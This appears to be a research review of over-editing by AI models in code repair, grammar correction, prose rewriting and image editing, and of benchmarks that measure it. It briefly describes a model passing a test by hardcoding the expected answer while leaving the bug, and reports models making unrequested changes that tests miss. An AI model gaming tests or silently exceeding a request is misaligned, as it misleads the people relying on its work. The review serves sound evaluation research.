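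The processor readings are the most worrying example. The function passes its tests, but any other program that reads the file line by line will now fail. Like "best efforts" in the designer's contract, the change is small but matters a great deal to someone who isn't expecting it.

The top two shares depend on which models are in the sample. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, and about four-fifths of its repairs had defensive checks. Among the other four models' repairs, 53% had defensive checks and 70% had rewritten data flow. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge seems to matter less. Five models labelled a separate sample of 500 repairs and agreed well on every category except changed outputs, where their agreement was moderate.

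The recurring additions, such as input checks and plot legends, make the function more general or more polished. Random copying errors would not produce this pattern, but it fits the first section's explanation that models follow a standard of good work learned in training. However, the wording of the request may have encouraged the additions, because a model told to "fix and complete" a function that is already complete might reasonably look for something missing.

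### When the larger patch is better

Three programmers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. For each pair, they judged which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. When the majority had a preference, it chose the patch with the lower excess edit distance in 95% of cases for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness. It chose the patch that added less complexity in only 73% and 69% of cases, respectively.

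Excess edit distance is therefore a good substitute for a reviewer's impression of how much has changed. It is weaker evidence that the smaller patch is better, because "faithful to the original" nearly means "small", and the programmers weren't asked which patch they would prefer in their own software.

In an audit of 100 working repairs with a high excess, one person found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82% of the repairs contained unnecessary edits. An alternative fix can be just as good as the known one. For example, if a loop stops one item too early, a programmer can extend the loop or handle the last item afterwards. The second option takes more code but is also correct.

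Sometimes the larger patch is better because the reference solution is faulty. Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, inspected repairs that fixed every planted bug but also changed other lines. In 1.9% of these, the extra change fixed a real bug in the reference solution.

Defensive checks are harder to judge. If users submit empty lists, a check for them is worth having even if no test covers it. But the calling code may already make that check. And if the new check returns zero for an empty list, a fault that used to stop the program with an error may instead produce a wrong number that nobody notices. Often only the programmer can tell which situation applies, so suggesting the check in a note is usually safer than adding it.

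A very small patch can also be bad. If a function returns the wrong answer for the one input a test covers, a model can add a line that returns the expected answer for that input and leave the fault in place. Rewarding the smallest passing patch would also reward this shortcut in ordinary software, where nobody has a correct version to compare with. Zhu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because they know what the function looked like before they broke it.

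### Counting which changed lines were needed

Chai and colleagues also plant bugs in working programs, but they have language models write the bugs. They score repairs on precision, the share of changed lines that were needed, and recall, the share of bugs fixed.

Suppose a 20-line function has two faulty lines. One model changes ten lines and fixes both bugs, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. Another changes one line and fixes one bug, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. An ordinary test suite passes the first answer and fails the second, but the results don't show that the first model rewrote half the function or that the second fixed one bug without making unnecessary changes.

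To calculate recall, the software applies the model's edits for one bug to a program in which all the other bugs are already fixed, then runs the tests. For precision, it tries leaving out parts of the model's edit to see which lines the fix depends on. It then gives credit for up to one or two more essential lines than the reference fix has, depending on the test set. A valid alternative that takes three lines instead of one can therefore get full credit, whereas excess edit distance would penalise it.

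A complete rewrite gets higher precision when a program has more bugs. Before any allowance for alternative fixes, changing all 20 lines of a program gives a precision of 5% if one line was faulty and 20% if four were. Precision scores are therefore comparable only between programs with similar numbers of bugs.

Chai and colleagues told every model to make minimal edits, so their main results show how much over-editing remains after such an instruction. On 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate, 79.0%, but a precision of 45.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7% with a precision of 71.8%. A second set of 484 programs has bugs that span several lines, and Chai and colleagues used it to test newer models as well:

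| Model | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.5 again changed more than it needed to, but here it passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the reverse. The strong link they found between small edits and correct ones may hold only for very short functions with tiny faults. On harder bugs, a broad rewrite sometimes succeeds where a narrow repair fails, and a developer who looked only at pass rates would choose the model that rewrites more.

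Programmers with more than five years of Python experience rated how targeted the patches were, and their ratings agreed fairly well with precision (rank correlation of 0.72). Chai and colleagues also sorted the needless edits into types. Two-thirds altered code blocks that were already correct, and only 9.8% added redundant checks, far below the 64% that Zhu and colleagues report for defensive checks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues looked at the most extreme rewrites and allowed several labels for each, while Chai and colleagues had already asked for minimal edits, which may have prevented many of the checks.

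### Benchmarks that rely on tests

Planted bugs are artificial, and real requests are vaguer. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EDIT-Bench*, collected requests from nearly 500 developers who used an editing tool in their daily work. Some highlighted a passage and typed "fix this", and others pasted an error message. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model can work out what such a request means. The best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the problems.

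The score doesn't show what else the model changed, unless the change makes a test fail. The typical highlighted passage had 138 tokens, in a file of about 4,500, and the models had to write out the whole file again, so they could change any line outside the passage. Chi and colleagues also removed trivial and stylistic requests, such as adding a single parameter or a comment. That makes sense in a test of difficult problems, but over-editing would have been easiest to spot in those requests. Since they recorded which passage each developer had highlighted, they could add a rough measure of over-editing by counting changes outside it. The request would require some of these changes, such as a new import at the top of the file.

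Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, checked how much benchmark tests would catch. They searched more than 150 coding benchmarks and found only two that combined general editing requests written by people with tests of the result. One of them, EDIT-Bench, had a median of four tests per problem. They examined 39 of its problems in which the tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of these, the tests would have missed an unrequested change elsewhere in the file. A language model did much of the labelling, so the figure is approximate.

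In one problem, the developer wants to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the layers, so a model that added them correctly but also changed the size of the network's filters would pass. In another problem, the developer asks for a new method that saves a table, and 5 of the 12 leading models deleted the existing method that prints it. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur recommend that benchmarks also test the old behaviour, which can catch such a deletion. These tests don't detect a rewrite that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

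The other benchmark in the audit, CanItEdit, included an early attempt to measure unnecessary code. Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, wrote 105 editing problems and measured ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that the tests never run. ExcessCode is easy to calculate because it doesn't require a known smallest fix, and it detects unused functions and branches for cases that never arise. But it treats a rewritten line as necessary if any test runs it, so it could have missed much of what GPT-5.4 added to the function with the off-by-one fault. The scores were also imprecise. GPT-4 scored 0.15 on detailed instructions, with a standard error of 0.09.

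| Measure | What it detects beyond a passed test | What it misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance (Zhu and colleagues) | Any unnecessary change to the code, however harmless | Changes to comments; it also penalises valid alternatives |
| Added complexity (Zhu and colleagues) | New branches, loops and nesting | Renamed variables and rewrites with the same structure |
| Precision and recall (Chai and colleagues) | Changed lines that the fix didn't need, and partial success | How much changed within a line |
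| ExcessCode (Cassano and colleagues) | New code that no test runs | Rewritten code that the tests do run |
| Pass rate on real requests (Chi and colleagues) | Nothing, though its requests are the most realistic | Any side effect that leaves the tests passing |

### Larger programs and coding agents

Most of this evidence comes from single functions, while professional programmers mostly work in larger programs. In the second set by Chai and colleagues, 228 of the 484 programs are buggy versions of just 32 files from real software repositories. The median length of those files is 378 lines. The difference in precision between models persisted when these programs were included, but the published scores combine them with the shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the bugs for the repository files, which may have affected its own results. Each bug is confined to a single file, so the scores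 don't measure how well a model limits its edits when a repair requires changing several files.

Chai and colleagues also gave models up to three attempts at 500 of the single-line problems, along with the tests and any error messages. The models fixed more bugs this way, but their precision usually stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most precise of the agents at about 50%. An error message shows that the answer is still wrong, but it doesn't discourage the model from changing more code. Once the tests pass, nothing prompts the agent to remove unnecessary changes.

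Real repositories increasingly contain code that other models wrote, and this may make over-editing worse. *CROCODIL (2026)* built 1,881 editing tasks from pull requests (proposed code changes) in the programming language Rust. In 14 of 16 pairings, a model changed more when editing another model's code than when editing its own, by up to 14%. Some of the extra changes may convert the code to the editing model's preferred style. If so, a team that switches between models could see the same lines rewritten back and forth, with every version passing the tests.

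## Testing edits to a person's writing

Edits to prose are harder to test than edits to code, because an essay can't be run to see whether it works. The smallest fix is also harder to identify, since most faulty sentences have several good corrections. An edit can also change a writer's meaning or voice while leaving every sentence correct. Scores for attributes such as formality can easily miss such a change, as they would miss "best efforts" in the designer's contract.

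*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) tested four correction systems on sentences by learners of English. One learner had written, "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly." The system that human judges ranked highest overall returned, "First, please let me buy something bad." The new sentence is grammatical, but it omits the advertisement and turns a complaint into a request. The system changed the meaning of 15 sentences in a sample of 100.

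### Minimal edits and fluency rewrites

Researchers distinguish two tasks in grammar correction, according to *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023). A minimal edit makes a sentence grammatical and otherwise leaves it alone, which helps learners see what they got wrong. A fluency edit can change anything as long as it keeps the meaning. In one sentence from *JFLEG*, people "are drag to buy" something. The minimal edit, "are dragged to buy", is correct but odd. The fluency edit changes the phrase to "are compelled to buy", which sounds natural but relies on a guess about what the learner meant.

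Either can be right, depending on the request. Suppose a man writing about his uncle asks a model to correct the grammar of this paragraph:

> My uncle teached me to drive in a field behind his house. He gave me many advices, and I forgot them all. I was sort of terrified. But he don't shout, not even when I hit the gate.

The model returns:

> My uncle taught me to drive in a field behind his house. He gave me a lot of advice, all of which I promptly forgot. I was terrified. However, he never shouted, even when I hit the gate.

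| Original | Model's version | Kind of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| teached | taught | Requested | The verb form was wrong |
| advices | advice | Requested | The noun has no plural |
| many | a lot of | Entailed | "Many" doesn't go with "advice" |
| and I forgot them all | all of which I promptly forgot | Mostly a side effect | Only "them" had to change, to "it"; "promptly" is new |
| sort of terrified | terrified | Side effect | The original was correct, and he is now more frightened |
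| But | However, | Side effect | The original was correct and less stiff |
| don't shout, not even | never shouted, even | Partly requested | "Didn't" was enough; "never" could cover every lesson |

All four sentences are now correct, but the story has changed slightly and the man's writing sounds more like a brochure. Whether even the requested changes are right depends on what he wants. "He don't" is normal in many dialects, and if he chose it to sound like his family, correcting it removes part of his voice.

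To score such an edit, software compares the model's changes with those in a reference, a correction written by a person. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's changes that match the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference's changes that the model made. The usual combined score is

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The score gives more weight to precision because, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, the standard tests treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. A careful human editor would make five changes to the paragraph, to "taught", "a lot of", "advice", "it" and "didn't". The model made seven changes, three of which match the editor's, so its precision is 0.43, its recall is 0.60 and its score is 0.45. If it had made only those three changes and missed the other two, it would have scored 0.88.

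The score therefore penalises needless changes heavily, but it penalises them all equally. Removing "sort of" lowers the score as much as adding "However", though the man may care far more about one than the other. The score also gives no credit for "never shouted", even though that change removed the error.

### How often models overcorrect

Researchers in this field call needless changes overcorrection, and recent models still make many of them. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on essays by English learners and students. When asked to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, the models caught many, but their precision was often below 45%. Telling them to make only minimal edits improved the combined precision and recall score of every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose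 score barely changed. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 percentage points, so the models left more real errors in place.

With the best instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a precision of 82.3% on a separate test set, compared with about 53% for the plain request. This matched the precision of the best model trained specifically for the task. The improvement suggests that much of Gemini's default overcorrection was not due to a lack of skill. But some of the gain probably came from learning the benchmark's conventions, because Karpo and Chernodub refined the instructions on similar essays and told the model which kinds of error to correct.

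Overcorrection looks worse in text that needs little correction. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), three small open models had a precision (the share of their changes that were correct) of 52% to 58% on learners' essays, but only 20% to 36% on a collection with fewer errors. Part of the drop occurs because there are fewer real errors to fix. A model that makes three needless changes per page has a precision of 77% if it also fixes ten real errors, but 25% if it fixes only one. Still, a competent writer will find most of the changes unnecessary.

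These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a model can choose a good correction that the reference doesn't contain. *Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) treats each faulty sentence as having a set of valid corrections, and a few references cover only part of that set. In *JFLEG*, four people corrected each sentence, and at least two of them gave exactly the same correction for only 36% of the sentences.

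In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 cases in which a version of GPT-4o trained for grammar correction differed from the reference correction. Two other language models compared the corrections, and human experts settled their disagreements. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases and the reference in 26%, and found them equally valid in 38%. A mismatch with the reference is therefore weak evidence that a correction is bad, though it can still be evidence that the correction was needless, since a judge may prefer a smoother sentence to one closer to the original. This version of GPT-4o was also trained on examples of restrained correction, so its departures from the reference were probably milder than those of an ordinary chat model.

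### How models and students revised the same essays

Another way to judge an edit is to compare it with the changes the writer would have made. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their first drafts after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

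The researchers compared the meaning of the drafts using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in one direction, into a region that no student's essay had occupied.

When asked for a general revision, the models also increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. The students typically changed their use of emotional words and of each part of speech by less than 5%. The students' edits show the direction of change they wanted better than the amount, because revising is tiring and a student may stop before the essay is as good as she would like.

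A request for a general revision invites large changes, so narrow instructions are a better test of side effects. Abdulhai and colleagues report large shifts even for "minimal edits", but under that name they instructed the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so a model that rewrote it was following instructions.

The grammar prompt was much narrower than the "minimal" prompt and changed the essays much less. Without the expert's comments, it shifted them by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini on one embedding scale, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" prompt. On another scale, adding the comments roughly tripled the shift under the grammar prompt, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The comments dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, which conflicted with the grammar prompt, so the models may have made some of the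 extra changes to follow the expert.

A small average shift can hide a serious change. One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready for them. When asked to edit for grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps". The new sentence still concludes that America isn't ready, although its reasoning now supports the opposite conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

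Their best-known figure, a rise of almost 70% in neutral essays, comes from a separate experiment on writing rather than editing. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. The share of essays that took no side, as classified by GPT-4o, was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini than among those who worked alone. People who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays similar to those of people who had no access.

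The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to rely on the model. Someone with no firm opinion may be more willing to let a model write the essay, so the model may not have caused all of the extra neutrality. The result also can't show what happens when a model edits an essay that already takes a side.

### What rewriting does to personal stories

Students' essays are fairly formal to begin with, but in *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) studied 300 personal stories averaging 244 words, including written recollections, transcripts of spoken histories and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three prompts. One asked only for a rewrite, another asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and the third asked it to improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.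 Van Nuenen compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

| Marker | Average change under the "improve" prompt |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Lexical diversity | +53% |
| Richness of vocabulary, an index based on words used only once (Honoré's R) | +33% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +9% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Variety of letter sequences | +3% |
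| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 commonest words | −12% |
| Repetition of vocabulary (Yule's K) | −20% |
| Contractions | −31% |

All three models moved every marker in the same direction, though GPT-5.4 changed the stories about half as much as the other two. The figure for dashes is large because the stories had few to begin with, but the share of stories with at least one dash still rose from 26% to 72%. Removing the word "improve" made almost no difference. The agreement between three companies' models suggests a shared standard of good prose rather than random slips, although several of the markers overlap in how they measure vocabulary, so they are not independent evidence.

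Twelve of the markers also moved in the same direction in recollections, spoken histories and Reddit posts. Contractions were the exception. In van Nuenen's main figures, they fell sharply in spoken histories, less in Reddit posts and hardly at all in recollections. In a separate breakdown for GPT-5.4, they fell only in spoken histories and rose in the other two. The study also gives conflicting accounts of whether spoken histories or Reddit posts changed most. In both accounts, recollections, the most formal of the three, changed least, as one would expect if the models were moving every story towards the same polished style.

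Rewriting can subtly change how a narrator comes across. A person describing a break-up wrote "I can't stop crying", and GPT-5.4 changed it to "I cannot stop crying", which sounds calmer. Across the stories, words such as "because" became rarer and phrases such as "looking back" more common, so narrators explained events less and reflected on them more. Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites altered form more than content, since their embeddings stayed close to those of the originals. But embeddings can miss a small reversal like the one in the essay about self-driving cars.

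Some of these changes are part of what the prompts requested, since rewriting a story means using different words, and "improve" is nearly as broad. Loss of voice is clearly a side effect only when the prompt asked the models to preserve voice. That prompt reduced the changes by about a third, but most of them still went in the same direction. None of the prompts asked only for grammar corrections, so the study can't show how much voice a writer would lose with that request.

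### Whether writers mind

Writers may like the changes. A learner who wrote that customers "are dragged to buy" something might be grateful for the fluency version. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on the model found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Perhaps voice matters less to people than researchers assume, at least in an essay written for a study that paid eight dollars.

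But a writer can prefer a finished text as a whole without consenting to each change that produced it. She can consent only to changes she asked for or knows about. The man with the uncle might prefer the model's paragraph overall and still object to "promptly" once someone pointed it out, because he had remembered the advice for weeks. The heavy users had asked the model to write much of their essays, so we can't infer much from their satisfaction about changes that people neither requested nor noticed.

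A writer can also consent to changes broadly. If she says "make this sound better, however you like", new wording is not a side effect, but a new fact still is. She can also consent afterwards by reviewing marked changes. This works well for five changes but badly for 80, because many people would simply accept them all.

Researchers could test whether writers who prefer an edited version of their work would also agree to the changes in it. Writers would submit their own work for a grammar check, choose between the original and the edited version, and say what had changed. The researchers would then show them every change and let them accept or reject each one. If writers who preferred the edited version accepted nearly all of its changes, that would be a good reason to let models edit more freely by default. If they rejected many, some of their satisfaction would have come from not noticing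 those changes.

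## Making and testing local edits in images

A writer can review each marked change to a paragraph and reject some of them, but this doesn't work for a photograph, because nearly every one of an edited copy's million pixels may differ from the original, mostly by amounts too small to see. Other unrequested changes are obvious. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows two made by Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor. It beautified a person while adding an object to their portrait, and it moved an elephant while removing something from another picture.

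### Why one new word changes the whole picture

Most image editors use a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, describe how training works. The software compresses a real picture into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

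Here *z*₀ is the compressed picture, *ε* is the noise, and *α*ₜ sets the proportions of the mixture. Given the noisy grid and a caption, the model learns to predict the noise. It can then make a new picture as follows:

1. The software fills a grid with pure noise.
2. The model predicts the noise in the grid, taking the prompt into account, and the software removes a little of it.
3. They repeat this for a few dozen steps.
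4. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

Suppose the designer's prompt is "a lighthouse under a cloudy sky". She likes the result, so she keeps the starting noise and changes only "cloudy" to "clear". The new word affects the prediction for every part of the grid, so after one step the two grids differ slightly everywhere, including where the lighthouse will be. The next prediction starts from the altered grid, so the differences can grow.

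This is made worse because diffusion models settle the layout in the early steps and the fine detail later. In *MCIE*, Bai, Gu and colleagues (2026) also observed this pattern in image editors. While the grid is still mostly noise, a small difference can change the lighthouse's height or position, and the later steps then add detail to the altered lighthouse.

She could start from the existing picture instead, by adding some noise to it and having the model remove the noise under the new prompt. The amount of noise then limits what can change. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Granularity Navigation in Image Editing*, examined this with a request to turn a round cake into a square one. At low noise levels, the model altered the texture of the cake but struggled to change its shape. At high levels, the whole picture drifted and new things appeared in the background. They measured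 the problem by comparing the model's predictions under the old and new prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert (1-M)\odot \Delta V \rVert}{\lVert \Delta V \rVert}$$

Δ*V* is the difference between the two predictions, and *M* is 1 inside the target region and 0 outside it. The ratio *ρ* measures how much of the change falls outside the target. If the difference has size 4 inside the target and 3 outside, its total size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so *ρ* is 3/5 = 0.6. The ratio was lowest at middle noise levels, so Lu and colleagues concentrate the editing steps there. This reduces drift, but the model can still change the rest of the picture.

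### Ways of holding the rest still

Prompt-to-Prompt, a method from 2022, reuses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. The software saves the maps while the model makes the original picture and applies them when it runs the altered prompt. The word "lighthouse" then affects the same part of the picture as before, so the layout mostly stays the same, though colours and textures can change. To edit a photograph, the software must first work out the noise from which the model would have produced it, and any error in that step alters the photograph before the edit begins.

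Prompt-to-Prompt requires a description of the whole picture. InstructPix2Pix, also from 2022, accepts an instruction such as "make the sky clear" because its developers trained it on edit instructions, each with a pair of pictures from before and after the edit. They needed far more pairs than anyone had collected, so they used the language model GPT-3 to write the instructions and Prompt-to-Prompt to generate about 313,000 pairs. Any side effects of Prompt-to-Prompt therefore became part of InstructPix2Pix's training data.

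Newer editors such as Qwen-Image-Edit have access to the original picture at every step, but they still redraw all of it, including the parts they only need to copy. He and colleagues argue that over-editing in these models comes more from having no mechanism to limit where the edit can happen than from a lack of skill.

A mask provides such a limit by marking the region that may change. The user can paint one by hand, but the method of He and colleagues infers it from the request, without further training of the model:

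1. Attention maps give a rough region for the words that name the object.
2. The software averages the model's internal features inside and outside that region, then assigns each part of the picture to whichever average it resembles more.
3. The type of task determines where to look. An object to be removed is in the original, while an object to be added exists only in the emerging new picture. A replacement uses both regions.
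4. The software keeps the largest connected region, fills any holes and widens it slightly.
5. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, it restores the original everywhere else.

The restoration has to match the noise level of the current step, so the software mixes the original *z*<sub>src</sub> with the starting noise *ε* in the right proportion *σ*ₜ:

$$\hat{z}_t = M z_t + (1-M)\left[\sigma_t\,\epsilon + (1-\sigma_t)\,z_{\text{src}}\right]$$

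On a benchmark of 572 real images, this raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score for consistency outside the target from 90.1 to 94.4, while its score for following instructions stayed about the same (70.8 before, 71.2 after). A rival method that adjusts the model's attention raised consistency to 93.3 but lowered instruction following to 67.3. Step1X-Edit, another open editor, scored 94.0 for consistency without the mask and gained less than a point with it.

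The mask is weaker than a lock in a procedural system, because the model can still alter the rest of the picture during the last 13 steps. Restoring the original at step 20 as well made the results look slightly less natural, since the old and new content had fewer steps left to blend. When Qwen-Image-Edit shifted the camera angle, restoring the original around the edit produced something like two photographs stitched together.

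A mask that protects too much can spoil the requested change. *SR-Edit* (2026) presents a method that also tries to preserve the original outside the edit, and reports that it failed when asked to replace a wooden cabin with a large tent. The method overestimated the area to protect, and parts of the cabin and the tent blended together.

### Using a grammar to guide the picture

A mask suits an edit that stays in one place, but adding a floor to a building moves everything above it. *Pro-DG* handles such edits with a shape grammar like those used in procedural graphics. The software reconstructs a grammar from a photograph of a facade, and the user changes the number of floors or the arrangement of the windows. The software then matches each part of the new facade with the most similar part of the old one. It copies the outlines and the diffusion model's internal activations from the matched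 parts, resizes them, and uses them to guide the model. A new third floor can take its brickwork and windows from an existing floor.

Eighty people compared 40 of these edits with versions that the researchers had assembled by hand from pieces of the original and completed with Photoshop's generative fill. They found the two about equally realistic, but preferred *Pro-DG* for matching the requested layout and keeping the building's appearance. Keeping the appearance is a lower standard than leaving the rest unchanged, since the diffusion model redraws the whole facade.

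The method has trouble when the user adds a door to a facade that had none, because there is no door to copy and the model has to generate one without a reference.

### Scoring what changed and what stayed

Unlike the reproduction test of Vafa and colleagues, tests of editing usually score the requested change and the rest of the picture separately. Zang and colleagues describe several measures for the rest:

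- Pixel difference is the average change in the pixels' values.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- Feature similarity uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then compares the lists.

*Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image editors, adds the unchanged ratio, which is the share of pixels outside the edit that changed by less than a small threshold.

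All of these need a mask when the edit is local. Measured over the whole picture, they would also penalise the requested change.

For example, suppose the designer's picture has 1,000 pixels, 50 of them in the lighthouse door, and she asks for a red door. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a pixel counts as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.02. The last two columns cover the 950 pixels outside the door:

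| Result | Door is red | Average pixel difference | Unchanged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | No | 0 | 100% |
| Red door, frame slightly altered | Yes | 0.002 | 98% |
| Red door, a gull missing from the sky | Yes | 0.020 | 96% |
| Red door, whole picture slightly brighter | Yes | 0.030 | 0% |
| New picture of a lighthouse with a red door | Yes | 0.270 | 10% |

The frame has 19 pixels that change by 0.1 each, and the gull has 38 that change by 0.5. In the brighter picture, all 950 pixels change by 0.03. In the new picture, 855 pixels change by 0.3 and the other 95 happen to match.

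Both measures of preservation rank the copy first, although it lacks the requested change. A test that checks only the door can't distinguish between the other four results, so a completely new picture passes. The unchanged ratio ranks the new picture above the slightly brighter one. The designer might never notice the extra brightness, but she would probably mind losing the gull. The extra brightness should have little effect on feature similarity, but losing the gull might have little effect too, since both pictures show a lighthouse by the sea.

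Adding the scores together doesn't necessarily help, because opposite failures can get the same total. In the protocol of *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a model that can read images gives from 1 to 10 points each for following the instruction, quality and preservation of detail. If it scored them independently, a flawless copy of the original could get 21 points (1 + 10 + 10), and so could a beautiful but entirely new picture that followed the instruction (10 + 10 + 1).

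The overall score that He and colleagues use is harder to exploit because it is the geometric mean of two averages. Qwen-Image-Edit scores √(70.8 × 90.1) = 79.9, while an editor that always returned the original image would score zero. However, the average for preservation includes failed edits, so ignoring a request still raises it. Image tests could avoid this by measuring preservation only for edits that succeed, as Zhu and colleagues did with code.

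A model used as a judge can, in principle, ignore a harmless change in brightness and notice the gull. *GEditBench v2* (2026) has its judge identify the intended target, ignore that area and decide which of two edited pictures better preserves everything else. This method still misses side effects inside the target, such as a door losing its handle when the edit turns it red.

Scores from judges and formulas can also differ. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) scored edits with both GPT-4.1 and SSIM outside the mask. In some settings, SSIM fell but GPT-4.1's scores did not drop significantly. SSIM may have registered texture changes that people wouldn't see, or GPT-4.1 may have missed real changes. Showing people the same image pairs would help determine which explanation is right.

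### What two large benchmarks measure

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents I2EBench 2.0, which has more than 2,000 images and 6,700 instructions. For many of the edits, GPT-4V answers a question about the result, such as how many cats are on a shoe rack. This checks only the requested change. Of the 16 categories for single edits, only region accuracy is designed to detect changes outside the target. It is measured by covering the target with white in both the original and edited images, then calculating the structural similarity (SSIM) between them.

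The results show that an editor can score well on preservation while failing at most of the edits it is asked to make. InstructEdit had the highest region accuracy, 77.1 out of 100, probably because it so often left the picture nearly as it was. It succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of requests to remove, replace or recolour an object. Qwen-Image scored 71.1 and succeeded in 78% to 88% of such requests, while FLUX.1 Kontext, another recent editor, scored 53.1 and succeeded in 63% to 78%.

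The white area also inflates the scores, since it is identical in both pictures. If the target covers a quarter of the picture and the rest has a similarity of 0.60, the total is about 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. Edits to large objects therefore appear to preserve the rest of the picture better than edits to small ones.

Ma and colleagues repeated the tests with two other models as judges. The ranking of the editors hardly changed, but the success rates did. On colour changes, Qwen-Image succeeded in 83% of cases according to GPT-4V, 78% according to Qwen3VL-8B and 70% according to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Scores from different judges are therefore not interchangeable, even when the judges rank the editors similarly.

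Zang and colleagues used human raters instead. Their benchmark, CDD-IIE Bench, has 1,353 edits in 21 tasks. Twelve experts rated the results of ten open models on three aspects of each edit, with four experts per aspect, giving 162,360 ratings. A September 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit had the highest average, 3.72 out of 5, just ahead of UniWorld-V2 at 3.70. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 4.41 on changing text in a picture but only 2.88 on resizing an object, which required getting an amount right.

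The survey treats preservation as one of the two main things to evaluate, but its published results don't score it separately. For edits that added an object, the experts rated compliance with the prompt, naturalness, and physical and detail coherence. A model that added the right lamp but also changed the curtains could score well on all three.

### How much recent editors disturb

*PaintBench* (2026) compares the number of pixels an editor changes with the number it needed to change, ignoring small differences in colour. On a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel canvas, the editors typically changed one to eight times the necessary area when the target was at least as large as a 256-by-256 square. For targets smaller than a 32-by-32 square, they changed about 50 to 1,400 times the necessary area.

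Much of that contrast is arithmetic, since an editor that disturbed half the canvas whatever the request would score 8 on a 256-by-256 target and about 840 on a 25-by-25 one. Based on these figures, the disturbance doesn't appear to shrink in proportion to the request, so tiny corrections cause the most disturbance relative to their size.

Xu and colleagues report a similar amount of unwanted change. On one benchmark of varied instructions, the unchanged ratio was 57.6% for FLUX.1 Kontext and 56.7% for Qwen-Image-Edit, so more than four in ten pixels outside the target changed by more than the threshold. Some of those changes may be invisible, as with the brighter lighthouse.

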